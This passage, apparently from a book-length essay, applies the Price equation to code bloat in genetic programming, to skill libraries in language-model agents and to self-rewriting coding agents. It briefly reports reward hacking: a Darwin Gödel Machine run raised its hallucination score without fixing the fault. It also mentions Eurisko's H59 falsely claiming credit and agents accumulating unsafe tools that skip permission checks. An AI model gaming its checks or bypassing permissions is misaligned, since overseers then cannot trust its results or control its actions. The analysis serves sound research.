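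If trees grow because extra code protects them from damaging cuts, the growth should eventually stop. In a tree of ℓ nodes with an active core of k nodes, a random cut has a probability of about k/ℓ of hitting the core. A population of N programs therefore takes about Nk/ℓ hits per generation, which drops below one when ℓ exceeds Nk. After that, most generations have no damaged children to select against. With 500 programs and a core of 497 nodes, the limit is about 250,000 nodes. For populations of 50, Langdon expected about 25,000. In ten such runs of up to 100,000 generations, the median of average tree size was about 42,500 nodes and the largest trees had millions, so the estimate is only rough.

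### Selection among blocks of code

Crossover copies branches, so blocks of code, like whole programs, have descendants. In 1994 the theoretical biologist Lee Altenberg argued that this produces selection among the blocks. A block multiplies inside programs if adding it to a program is more likely to raise the program's score than adding other blocks.

Altenberg called this property constructional fitness and distinguished it from the average score of the programs that already contain the block. A block at the core of every good program has a very high average score, but adding a second copy in the wrong place may ruin any program that receives it.

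Suppose a working block improves 10 percent of the programs that receive it, makes no difference to 30 percent and damages the other 60 percent. An idle block makes no difference to 90 percent and damages 10 percent. An improved program leaves seven offspring, an unchanged one leaves one, and a damaged one leaves none. On average, each copy of the working block then leaves 1.0 copies (0.7 + 0.3), and each copy of the idle block leaves 0.9. Later in the run, when most programs are already good, the working block may improve only 1 percent and damage 69 percent. It then leaves an average of 0.37 copies, while the idle block still leaves 0.9.

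Altenberg likewise expected programs to change from innovative to conservative code as a population matures. Selection at that stage favours blocks that are safe to copy over blocks that do work. In the two-level Price equation, the programs are now the groups and the blocks are the components. An idle block spreads because the programs that receive it survive, so unlike defective mitochondrial DNA in a yeast cell, it doesn't need to copy itself faster than its neighbours within the program.

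Altenberg's *Genome Growth and the Evolution of the Genotype-Phenotype Map* (1995) applies the same reasoning to living things. A new gene gives a genome new ways to vary, so selection on which new genes stay also shapes how the genome can vary later. Altenberg describes one consequence as a form of selection among genes.

Langdon's long runs look like the conservative stage. Between generations 312 and 1,828 of one run there were 758,500 crossovers, of which about 60 should have inserted one entire parent into the other, so the child could contain more than one complete solution. Such children didn't take over, and the average program still contained about one complete solution. Meanwhile, nodes with constant output came to make up a few percent of the population's code. This pattern fits Altenberg's argument, but a direct test would require counting how often programs survive after receiving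 each kind of block.

Selection can also eliminate a block before it becomes useful. In the MAX problem, a program has to produce the largest possible number from copies of 0.5, using only addition and multiplication, in a tree of limited depth. At first addition does better, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Once the branches are worth more than 2, multiplication does better, and the best trees need it near the root. By then multiplication may have disappeared from that part of the tree. Langdon found that the covariance between multiplication and score in the first few generations could predict which runs would fail many generations later.

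### A penalty that cancels selection for length

The most common remedy for bloat is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a program's length, multiplied by a coefficient c, from its score. Choosing c is difficult because the right value depends on the problem and the settings of the run. If c is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the population converges on tiny programs that do nothing useful.

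Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, used the Price equation to calculate c. Let s be the original score, and suppose programs leave offspring in proportion to the adjusted score, s − cℓ. The selection term for length is then proportional to

Cov(s − cℓ, ℓ) = Cov(ℓ, s) − c Var(ℓ)

This is zero when

c = Cov(ℓ, s) / Var(ℓ)

With a covariance of 20 and a variance of 100, c is 0.2, so a program that is ten nodes longer than another needs two more points to leave as many offspring. The value of c is the slope of the best-fitting line through a plot of score against length, so subtracting cℓ means judging each program by how far its score is above or below that line. The slope changes as the population evolves, so the genetic programming system has to recalculate c in every generation. If longer programs score worse, c is negative and the penalty becomes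 a bonus, which keeps the average length from shrinking.

The same method can make average length follow a chosen path. Let D be the desired change in one generation. Dividing the selection term by the average adjusted score gives

D = [Cov(ℓ, s) − c Var(ℓ)] / (s̄ − c ℓ̄)

and solving for c gives

c = [Cov(ℓ, s) − D s̄] / [Var(ℓ) − D ℓ̄]

Suppose the average score is 40 and the average length is 50 nodes. Without a penalty, the average program grows by half a node per generation. A penalty of c = 0.2 per node stops the growth, and c = 0.4 shortens the average program by one node per generation.

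The method controlled program size very well in runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer. With the simple formula, average size stayed near its starting value, drifting a little. With explicit targets, Poli and McPhee could hold average size at 150 nodes, raise it by one node per generation, make it rise and fall between 100 and 200 nodes, or leave it uncontrolled until it reached 250 nodes and then hold it there.

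These results measure program size, so they don't show whether controlling it hurts performance. It could, because with c at 0.2, a program that scores three points more than another but has 20 more nodes ends up one point behind. If every good solution is much longer than the target, the run may never find one. For hard limits on length, Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the length of the smallest possible solution and adding perhaps 50 to 200 percent. A similar margin would make sense for a target.

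Lexicographic parsimony pressure, a different penalty, can do harm. Under it, the shorter program wins whenever two scores tie. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses a constructed problem in which a program has to gain several leaves before its score improves. A program can collect these leaves one at a time by chance when there is no penalty, but under the penalty it loses ties to shorter programs as soon as it gains the first leaf. The covariant penalty also favours the shorter of two programs with equal scores when c is positive, so it could block the same kind of improvement.

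Even a hard limit on program length has side effects. Many systems copy the parent into the next generation when a child is too long. Parents close to the limit are the most likely to produce oversized children, so they are copied more often than others, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. Poli and colleagues recommend giving the oversized child a score of zero or trying the crossover again.

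### Using the penalty on other traits

The derivation holds for any trait z, not just length. Subtracting c times z from the score s cancels linear selection for z when c = Cov(z, s)/Var(z). An agent could apply this to the running time of its tools, or to the number of other tools each one calls.

Penalising a trait requires measuring it in every component. Program size is easy to measure exactly by counting nodes. A penalty on false claims of credit, like those of H59 in Eurisko, would require knowing which rules had contributed to each discovery, and anyone who knew that could correct the credit directly. If the measurement is imperfect, the penalty applies only to the cases it detects, as with the unwanted traits that researchers have tracked in reinforcement learning.

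The formula also doesn't distinguish a trait that causes good results from one that merely accompanies them. If a library's longer tools score better because they check their input, a length penalty cancels the part of that advantage that correlates with length.

The penalty controls only the average, too. A library could keep the same average running time while a few tools became extremely slow.

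### Code growth when a language model writes the variants

Crossover has no overall bias in size, but a language model that rewrites code may well have one. Programs could then grow even if length did not covary with fitness. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) tracked programs that language models repeatedly rewrote in an evolutionary search on three classes of benchmark problem. The code tended to become more complex with repeated prompting, and the added complexity sometimes made it perform worse.

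Because that search also selected among programs, the trend alone doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) isolates rewriting by having language models rewrite programs repeatedly without selection. It uses several models, prompts and starting programs in a small restricted language to test whether the programs stay diverse or converge on a few forms. Recording program length in the same experiment would directly measure any bias the models have toward longer or shorter programs.

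*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of machine-written code, provides evidence closer to practice. It describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own earlier solutions. The code became wordier and its structure deteriorated in most runs. This looks like a transmission effect, because each agent was extending its own solution instead of choosing among rivals. Explicit instructions about quality improved the initial code, but it then deteriorated just as fast.

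The review suggests two possible causes in the models' training. Reward models may give higher scores to longer answers, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Researchers have not tested either explanation on code quality.

The covariant penalty can compensate for a rewriter's bias if the agent knows how large the bias is. In the earlier example, if rewriting adds one node to every program per round, selection has to remove one node, so c has to be 0.4 instead of 0.2. An agent that keeps extending a single program can't use this method because it has no other versions to select from.

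## Skill libraries kept by language-model agents

Many language-model agents store what they learn as separate skills instead of extending a single program. A skill is a short set of instructions, sometimes with code, for a recurring kind of task. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, established this approach by writing small programs, adding them to a library, and retrieving the ones that matched its current task. In newer systems, a language model also revises skills after a success or failure, merges similar ones and deletes others.

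A skill has no effect until its text enters the model's prompt, whereas a rule in a classifier system can compete whenever its condition matches. Prompts have limited room, so most systems load only a few skills in full. Some have a language model choose from a list of titles and short descriptions. Others convert the task and the skill descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then load the closest matches. A skill's survival can therefore depend on how often the agent retrieves it as well as on how well it performs.

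### Being retrieved and being kept

Suppose an agent deletes every skill that it hasn't retrieved within a certain period, and may also delete a retrieved skill if the results are poor. Let q be the chance that the agent retrieves a skill at least once in the period, and k the chance that it keeps the skill after using it. The skill's fitness is

w = q k

If an agent keeps each of two skills 90 percent of the time after use, but its chance of retrieving them, q, is 90 percent for one and 30 percent for the other, their fitnesses are 0.81 and 0.27. A skill can have a high q because it is for a frequent task or because its description is broad enough to match many requests. Rewriting the description can raise q even if the instructions stay the same.

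The other factor, k, depends on how the system judges a skill. If the system looks only at whether the task succeeded, k favours skills for easy tasks. Suppose the agent retrieves skill A for easy tasks, where it succeeds 90 percent of the time with or without the skill, and skill B for hard tasks, where the skill raises its success rate from 10 to 40 percent. A's recorded success rate is more than twice B's, although A contributes nothing.

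Some systems don't delete skills for lack of use. Fitness is then q k + (1 − q), so the two skills with a k of 0.9 have fitnesses of 0.91 and 0.97. The skill that the agent retrieves less often then has the advantage, because an unused skill can't get a bad record.

### A check needed in 2 percent of iterations

Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested a deletion rule that depends only on whether a skill is retrieved. Their agent works on one machine-learning problem at a time. In each iteration it writes a solution, runs it, receives a score and may record new skills. Before the next attempt, the language model reads the title, description and trigger of every skill and selects any that seem relevant. The rule deletes a skill if the model does not select it for five iterations in a row.

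Suppose a skill describes a check that matters in 2 percent of iterations, and the agent selects it exactly when it matters. There is a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) that it won't be needed in the first five iterations, in which case the agent deletes it, however valuable it is.

| Share of iterations in which the agent selects the skill | Chance of deletion after the first five | Average iterations before deletion |
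|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 59% | 6.9 |
| 20% | 33% | 10.3 |
| 50% | 3% | 62 |

Suppose a library holds 100 such checks and 100 tips. A check saves 100 points when needed, which averages 2 points per iteration. A tip adds 1 point in half of all iterations, which averages 0.5. After five iterations, about 10 checks and 97 tips remain, and the average value of a skill has fallen from 1.25 to 0.64. The covariance between fitness and intended value is −0.33. Testing the skills more accurately wouldn't change this, because the rule doesn't use test results.

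The agent may write the check again after the next failure. But the check has only a 10 percent chance of being needed again within five iterations, so it would be in the library only about one in ten times it was needed. The agent would have to keep the unused check for 114 iterations to give it a 90 percent chance of surviving until its first use.

### What deletion did in practice

Tam and colleagues compared this rule with two others and with a library that only grows. The first alternative merges a new skill with an existing one if their texts are similar enough. The second promotes a skill to a standing rule, which then appears in every prompt. The team tested three OpenAI models on two benchmarks, one of ten machine-learning competitions with 100 iterations each, and one of 50 problems in writing fast code for graphics processors, with 50 iterations each.

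| Rule | Average improvement over the unmanaged library | Range across the six combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 4.1% | 1.0% to 6.8% |
| Promotion | 3.0% | 1.0% to 6.0% |
| Merging | 2.2% | 0.7% to 4.5% |

The unmanaged library was 2.1 percent better than having no skills. Deletion improved the result in all six combinations of model and benchmark, which would rarely happen if it had no effect. But the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, and the three rules share the same baseline, so a few unlucky baseline runs would have made all three look better than they were.

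The rule also limits the size of a library. On average, gpt-oss-120b, the weakest model, selected 6.4 to 7.1 skills per attempt, so it could keep at most about 35 older skills over five iterations. In the competitions it ended with 31 skills, compared with 312 in the unmanaged library. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model, selected only 0.5 to 0.6 skills per attempt, so it could keep about three older ones. Its results still improved by 1.0 percent on one benchmark and 4.6 percent on the other, although its library can have held little that was more than a few iterations old.

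Deletion may have helped by removing bad advice or by leaving a shorter list to search. Deleting skills at random until the same number remained would distinguish these explanations, but the study did not test this.

The study also couldn't reveal much harm from losing rare checks. A run's result was its best valid attempt, so a crash wasted only one iteration. The library started empty for each task, and a check needed in 2 percent of iterations would be needed only once or twice in a run. In an agent that keeps its library for months, or one whose failures have serious consequences, the same rule could perform much worse.

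Protective skills, meaning those meant to prevent failures, were not generally at a disadvantage. Tam and colleagues used keywords to separate them from skills meant to raise the score. About three quarters of the skills GPT-6 Sol selected were protective, compared with just under half of gpt-oss-120b's. These figures cover only the skills that the agent selected, so they don't measure how many rare checks it deleted.

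Merging had a different fault, which belongs in the transmission term. The model had been instructed to remove problem-specific details when merging skills. One skill recorded that a particular expression lacked a closing parenthesis, but after three merges only general advice about balancing brackets remained. The error came back in iteration 79. In iteration 80 the agent retrieved the merged skill, left the faulty expression unchanged and failed again.

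Promotion can credit a skill merely for being present. To qualify, a skill must have been in the prompt during at least one iteration that set a new best result. In the baseline runs, about 35 percent of iterations in the first tenth of a run set a new best. At that rate, a useless skill selected three times in that period would have a 73 percent chance of qualifying. In one competition, the agent promoted a rule about refining LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. The agent later switched to a neural network, which produced all 14 of the new bests from then on, and the LightGBM rule was in the prompt for each of them.

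The largest gain in the study, 8.6 percent, came from a method that discards very little. It keeps a short summary of every past attempt and lets the agent reopen the full record. A library could likewise archive unused skills instead of deleting them. A rarely needed check would then take up one line in a list, though the agent would still have to notice that line when it mattered.

### Full credit for every skill retrieved

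SELM, a system described by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, keeps two numbers for each skill. *Confidence* is a count that a language model raises or lowers after reading records of recent tasks. *Utility* is a running average of the rewards, between 0 and 1, on tasks for which the agent retrieved the skill. With each batch of tasks, the new utility is

0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average reward in the batch

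The agent retrieves three skills per task, and SELM credits each one with the whole reward. If one skill solved the task and the other two did nothing, all three records improve equally.

SELM also uses utility in retrieval, ranking the skills in a task's category by 0.4 times their relevance plus 0.6 times their utility. Skills A and B from the earlier example would end up with utilities of about 0.9 and 0.4, which gives A a lead of about 0.3. If relevance also runs from 0 to 1, B has to be about 0.75 more relevant to overtake A. Success on easy tasks therefore raises q as well as k, as long as A and B are in the same category.

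Hu and colleagues print four skills from a finished library for spreadsheet tasks. Three of them, on where to save the output, date ranges and matching data across sheets, have utilities of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44. Such different skills are unlikely to be equally useful, but they would get similar scores if utility mostly measured how often spreadsheet tasks succeed.

SELM deletes a skill when its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence falls to zero. The utility threshold rarely removes a useless skill on easy tasks, because a skill starting from 0.5 would need five batches in a row with no reward to fall below it. A skill for tasks that the agent can't yet solve is more likely to be deleted, even if its advice is sound. The name of a deleted skill goes into a "graveyard" and can't be reused, but the same advice can return under another name.

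Despite the crude credit, SELM's record-keeping helped. Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the spreadsheet benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.6:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.5% |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4% |
| Without utility in retrieval | 49.2% |
| Without any utility score | 46.3% |
| Without the validation test | 42.5% |

The same model scored 44.3 percent with no skills. The validation test compares the whole library before and after an update on a separate set of tasks, and rejects the update if the score doesn't improve. Without this test, the agent did slightly worse than if it had never written a skill. The test partly corrects for errors in crediting individual skills, because a harmful skill with a good record still lowers the library's score. Each figure comes from a single benchmark, with no margin of error given.

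SELM doesn't apply this test to the skills it deletes at the end of each pass through the training tasks. A mistaken deletion can therefore affect later rounds, but it can't directly spoil the final result, because SELM returns the best-scoring version of the library it has tested.

### Leaving skills out at random

*SKILLSMITH* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests what a skill contributes by sometimes withholding it during training. Each time the agent retrieves a set of skills, the system drops each one with a fixed probability and records the result. It then compares runs where the agent had a skill with runs where it was retrieved but withheld.

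This corrects the error in the example of A and B. Tasks that retrieve A succeed 90 percent of the time whether or not the system withholds it, so its estimated effect is zero. Tasks that retrieve B succeed 40 percent of the time when the agent sees it and 10 percent when the system withholds it, so its estimated effect is 0.3. The ease of the tasks does not bias these estimates, because chance alone decides whether the agent sees the skill.

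Wei and colleagues also estimate whether two skills do better or worse together than their separate effects would predict, so a skill that mainly helps other skills can get credit. But a library of 14 skills has 91 pairs, and many will seldom occur together. The method pulls estimates based on little evidence towards zero, and it ignores effects that need three or more skills.

SkillSmith turns these estimates into a fitness, which is the gain per unit of text from giving a skill slightly more room in the prompt. It deletes a skill only when the evidence makes a positive fitness very unlikely. Unlike the five-iteration rule, this would keep the rare check. In 1,000 runs, the agent would retrieve the check about 20 times. If the system withheld one retrieved skill in five, it would withhold the check about four times, too few to learn much. The estimate would stay close to its starting point,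 where positive and negative effects are equally likely, so there would be too little evidence to delete the check.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to work without skills it needs, which is acceptable in training but less so when a failure does real damage. The calculation also assumes that a skill's effect stays constant while the system measures it, even though the library keeps changing.

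With a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, SkillSmith correctly answered 72.2 percent of questions about government financial documents. The same model scored 52.7 percent with its initial library and 63.9 percent with EvoSkill, an earlier system that revises skills but not tools. These scores are averages of five runs with standard deviations of about one point, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

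Wei and colleagues tested their system without the random dropping, the allocation of prompt space and the deletion rule. The final library had 21 skills instead of 14, and accuracy on a set of web-search questions fell from 33.7 to 26.6 percent. In a longer test, they changed the tasks after 30 rounds and damaged the tools after 60. The version without these parts accumulated more than 80 skills and tools, and its accuracy fell from 68 to below 35 percent. The full system kept fewer than 28, and its accuracy recovered to nearly 70 percent. Managing the library helped, but these tests can't isolate the effect of deletion because they removed all three parts at once.

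### Changing what the agent finds

A system can also keep every skill and change only how likely each one is to be retrieved. *SE-GoS* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) links skills in a network and finds them by following links from those that match the task. For every attempt, it records which skills were retrieved, which ones the agent opened or ran, and the reward. It therefore doesn't reward a skill merely for being in the prompt, as SELM does.

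After any attempt with a positive reward, SE-GoS adds a tenth of the reward to the strength of almost every link that leads to a skill the agent used. If a skill was retrieved for at least two tasks but used in none, the system halves the strength of its links to skills with similar wording. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that strengthening a link doesn't establish that the skill caused the success. A skill used in easy tasks still gains stronger links, which make it easier to find next time.

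The system also marks a pair of skills to be kept apart if the agent has used them together in at least one failed attempt and never in a successful one. The agent has to succeed with the pair in two different tasks to remove the mark. But the mark stops the system from retrieving the two skills together, so the agent can remove it only if it finds one of them by browsing the library itself.

If the agent used a skill in a failed attempt but the skill ranked low in the search, a language model rewrites the skill's description. The system tries several versions and keeps the one that ranks highest for the relevant tasks, unless that version would push out other skills the agent had used. This selects directly for descriptions that match requests. The agent may have been wrong to use the skill there, and the new wording would make that mistake easier to repeat.

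Fu and colleagues tested SE-GoS on 87 technical tasks with a library of 1,000 skills and two attempts per task. One round of changes raised the average reward from 52.4 to 59.4 percent. The reward was 59.8 percent after a second round but 54.0 percent after a third, while the number of links rose from 863 to 1,502. The team suggests that later rounds learned from records that the changed network had produced, so the new links partly repeated its earlier rankings. Chance could account for some of these differences, since the team ran no significance tests.

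Some of the first round's gain carried over to new tasks. When Fu and colleagues changed the network using 50 tasks and tested it on the other 37, it scored 58.3 percent, compared with 52.9 percent for a fixed network. In a separate comparison of the three kinds of change, adjusting link strength alone added 6.5 points and rewriting descriptions alone added 2.8.

New skills face a related difficulty because they have no record of use. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives them a temporary advantage in retrieval and restores an earlier version of the library if performance falls. The retrieval advantage raises q long enough for the system to observe a new skill in use.

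### Wrongly chosen skills in large libraries

When an agent doesn't load a good skill that is in its library, retrieval has failed. Song and Wei (2026) measured how this changes as a library grows. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *SKILLVINE* that Song and Wei found that expanding a small collection to 202 skills reduced performance by up to 21 percent. Up to 68 percent of that loss came from skill shadowing, in which the agent increasingly picks inappropriate skills.

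*Skill-Use* (2026) tested agents with libraries of 1 to 30 skills. In most failed runs with the larger libraries, the agent used no skill. It seldom picked the wrong one, and when it did, the main cause was a broad description that overlapped with another skill's. Performance fell as libraries grew from 1 to 10 skills, then mostly levelled off. An agent with a few dozen skills may therefore ignore its library more often than it picks the wrong skill.

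There is no agreed size at which a library becomes too large. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) fits a curve on which skill-selection accuracy halves at about 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini, both old models. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) shows a much gentler decline, from 92 percent at 64 skills to 64 percent at 256. In *SkillOps* (2026), the success rates of three methods each stayed within about four points between 200 and 2,000 skills, even though the share of damaged skills increased. Another method lost about four points for every additional 1,000 skills.

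Some agents even do better with more skills. On household tasks in a text-based game, *CaSKG* (2026) found that one model did best with 1,000 skills and another with 500. The benefit of pruning therefore depends on the search method. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) found that loading the entire library worked slightly better than searching it at 200 skills, but searching worked better for larger libraries. The agent also processed much less text when it searched. Going from 500 to 2,000 skills tripled the amount of text when the agent loaded everything, but hardly changed it when the agent searched.

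Search by similarity can miss skills that other skills depend on. *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for cooling an object, which requires the agent to have picked the object up. The descriptions of the two skills have little in common, so a search for the cooling task may miss the skill for picking up. Such a helper has a low q even if it is essential. A rule that deletes unused skills then removes a skill that the agent needed but didn't find.

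SkillDAG, a system by Bai and colleagues, lets the agent record which skills depend on each other and which conflict. In a library of 1,000 skills, plain similarity search put the right skill among its top five results in 10.8 percent of searches, while SkillDAG did so in 78.2 percent. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the average reward was 10.4 percent with similarity search, 17.2 percent with the whole library in the prompt and 27.3 percent with SkillDAG.

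### Skills written by agents, by people and not at all

A library can also fail because its skills weren't good to begin with. Hu and colleagues compared SELM with an agent that had no skills, one with a document written by a human expert for each benchmark, and one with a skill that a language model wrote once and never revised. For Claude Opus 4.6, the percentages of tasks solved were:

| Benchmark | No skills | Human-written | Model-written, never revised | SELM |
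|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed professional tasks | 31.5 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 50.7 |
| Questions on financial documents | 45.3 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 62.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 44.3 | 46.1 | 45.8 | 56.8 |
| Research-level mathematics | 35.2 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 61.3 |

The human and unrevised model versions scored within about two points of each other. SELM did far better than both, but it could test its skills on practice tasks and change them, while the expert's document stayed as it was. A fairer comparison of human and machine authors would let the expert revise the document after seeing the same results.

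In *EVOSKILL-S1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate generation from later improvement more clearly. They built an initial library from a model's attempts at about 17,000 mathematics problems, and another from programming problems. A second model then altered and combined these skills, and the system tested each new version on the problem that had prompted it, and sometimes on a few related problems. It kept the versions that worked best. Testing one new skill at a time avoids having to divide credit among several.

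With a small Qwen model and the smaller of two library sizes, the initial skills raised accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 40.7 to 66.3 percent, and breeding raised it further to 69.9. The initial library also supplied most of the total gain on five of the other six benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, all of the gain came from breeding, which raised the score from 41.9 to 45.6. Most of the improvement in this system therefore came from writing the initial skills, whereas in SELM a skill written once did little. One likely reason is that Wang's initial library already drew on thousands of attempts.

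SELM's history also shows that more skills aren't necessarily better. In one run with another Qwen model, five new skills left accuracy on the selection tasks at 17.5 percent. In the next round, the system added two skills and lowered the confidence of four, and accuracy rose to 30 percent. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence for managing the library, but the two new skills could also have caused the gain, since both changes happened in the same round.

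### Unsafe tools and memories

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues examined unsafe tools and memories that accumulate in self-improving agents. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues credit them with the first empirical evidence that such agents can develop unsafe behaviour by accumulating experience without guidance.

A growing number of unsafe tools doesn't by itself show that selection favours them. Suppose 5 percent of the tools an agent writes are unsafe. If it writes 100 tools per round and deletes none, the number of unsafe tools rises by five every round, but their share stays at 5 percent. The problem then comes from how the agent writes tools and from the lack of any safety review. Retrieval could also be responsible, if the agent applies an otherwise harmless memory in a situation where it does damage.

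Selection would raise the share of unsafe tools in a library if the agent kept them more often than safe ones. Suppose that in each round the agent keeps 90 percent of unsafe tools and 60 percent of safe ones, perhaps because skipping a permission check makes a tool finish more often. Among tools written at the same time, the unsafe share would grow from 5 percent to 29 percent in five rounds. To detect this, a researcher could label tools as safe or unsafe when the agent writes them, then compare the unsafe share among the surviving tools with the share expected under random deletion. Because agents can also rewrite tools, the researcher would need to check the labels again after each revision.

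Lin and colleagues argue that once a dangerous tool enters a library and proves useful, it stays for all later generations. A rule that deletes unused tools would not remove it, because the agent keeps using it. The same rule would probably delete a safety check that the agent needs in 2 percent of iterations.

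## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent with a skill library can change its skills but not the program that retrieves and deletes them. Some coding agents can rewrite that program too. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such a proof is hardly ever possible for real programs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

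### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout, and the code around it, which gives the model its instructions and tools and organises its work. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round goes like this:

1. DGM draws a parent from its archive, which at first contains only that agent.
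2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts some benchmark tasks, starting with ten.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The archive never deletes anything, so even poor agents keep some chance of becoming parents. DGM draws each agent with a probability proportional to

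1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it has solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight is only 0.05 and the two are about equal. An agent's fitness therefore depends on how often DGM has already copied it, as well as on its score.

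Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in Python projects, and for 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The first agent solved 20 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and 14 percent of the Polyglot ones. The best agents from the full system and from three reduced versions solved:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
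|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the most difference. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents, and a system that always built on the best scorer might have abandoned that line. The gap between 38 and 30 percent on Polyglot is only four tasks out of 50. But three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the gap is probably not due to luck in a single run.

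Self-editing also improved the transmission term, the change introduced when an agent rewrites code. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the first agent made all the changes. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, such as ones for viewing a file by line and replacing a single passage. They had also begun making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

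Some of these changes also helped when the agent ran on a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model used during the search, the first agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, gaining only about one percentage point, or three tasks out of 225, with each of two Claude models.

In a separate case study on hallucination, one run raised its score without fixing the fault the score was meant to detect. DGM's agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, a restriction similar to Eurisko's protected layer, but this protection can't correct a flawed test.

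### Useless code in good agents

DGM copies an agent's code as a whole, so the within-agent selection term is zero and a tool is not selected against for helping the agent's other tools. The drawback is hitchhiking, because a child inherits all the code its parent did not edit, whether or not that code is useful.

Suppose one edit adds a file editor that raises the success rate by ten percentage points and a warning message that lowers it by two. The child is eight points better than its parent, so DGM often picks it as a parent, and its descendants inherit both the editor and the message. The message's harm is unlikely to show in the score, because an agent that solves about half of its tasks will typically score 6 or 7 points too high or too low by chance on a 60-task test. Detecting a two-point effect reliably would take roughly 10,000 attempts with the message and 10,000 without it.

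Proposals also come from a prompt to add or improve a feature or tool, not to remove one. The ablations removed only parts of the search, so they don't show how much of the evolved agents' final code was useful.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* calls this assumption into question. In that paper, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared the measures that three systems use to choose parents with the best success rate that each parent's descendants later reached. One of the systems was the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which builds on its best scorer. The correlations were:

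| Measure used to choose parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Record of the whole line of descent, HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) around this result. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term borrowed from the biologist Julian Huxley. HGM calculates the fraction of tests passed across the whole clade. Dairy breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

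Suppose agent P has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 20 of 80, while agent Q has solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 48 of 80. P has the higher score, 60 percent to 40. But Q's clade, meaning Q and its descendants, has solved 56 of 100 tasks and P's only 32, so HGM is more likely to build on Q. The descendants' results reflect how well a line rewrites itself, which the agent's own score may miss.

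HGM's measure was supposed to predict an agent's best descendant, so including that descendant would have made the correlations circular. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the entire branch that contained it, as well as the agent's own tests. They also gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, HGM's correlation is 0.87 on Polyglot but only 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above SICA's 0.44.

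HGM chooses a parent by drawing a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the success rate of that agent's clade. The agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when the clade has few tests, so HGM sometimes chooses such an agent over one whose clade has a better record. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows all the distributions to favour the clades with the best records.

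HGM also uses fewer tests. DGM tests every child as soon as it is created, whereas HGM chooses one agent and one task at a time and mostly picks agents that have done well. It creates a new agent when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

With 800 tests each, the three systems produced these results:

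| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stuck in a loop | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

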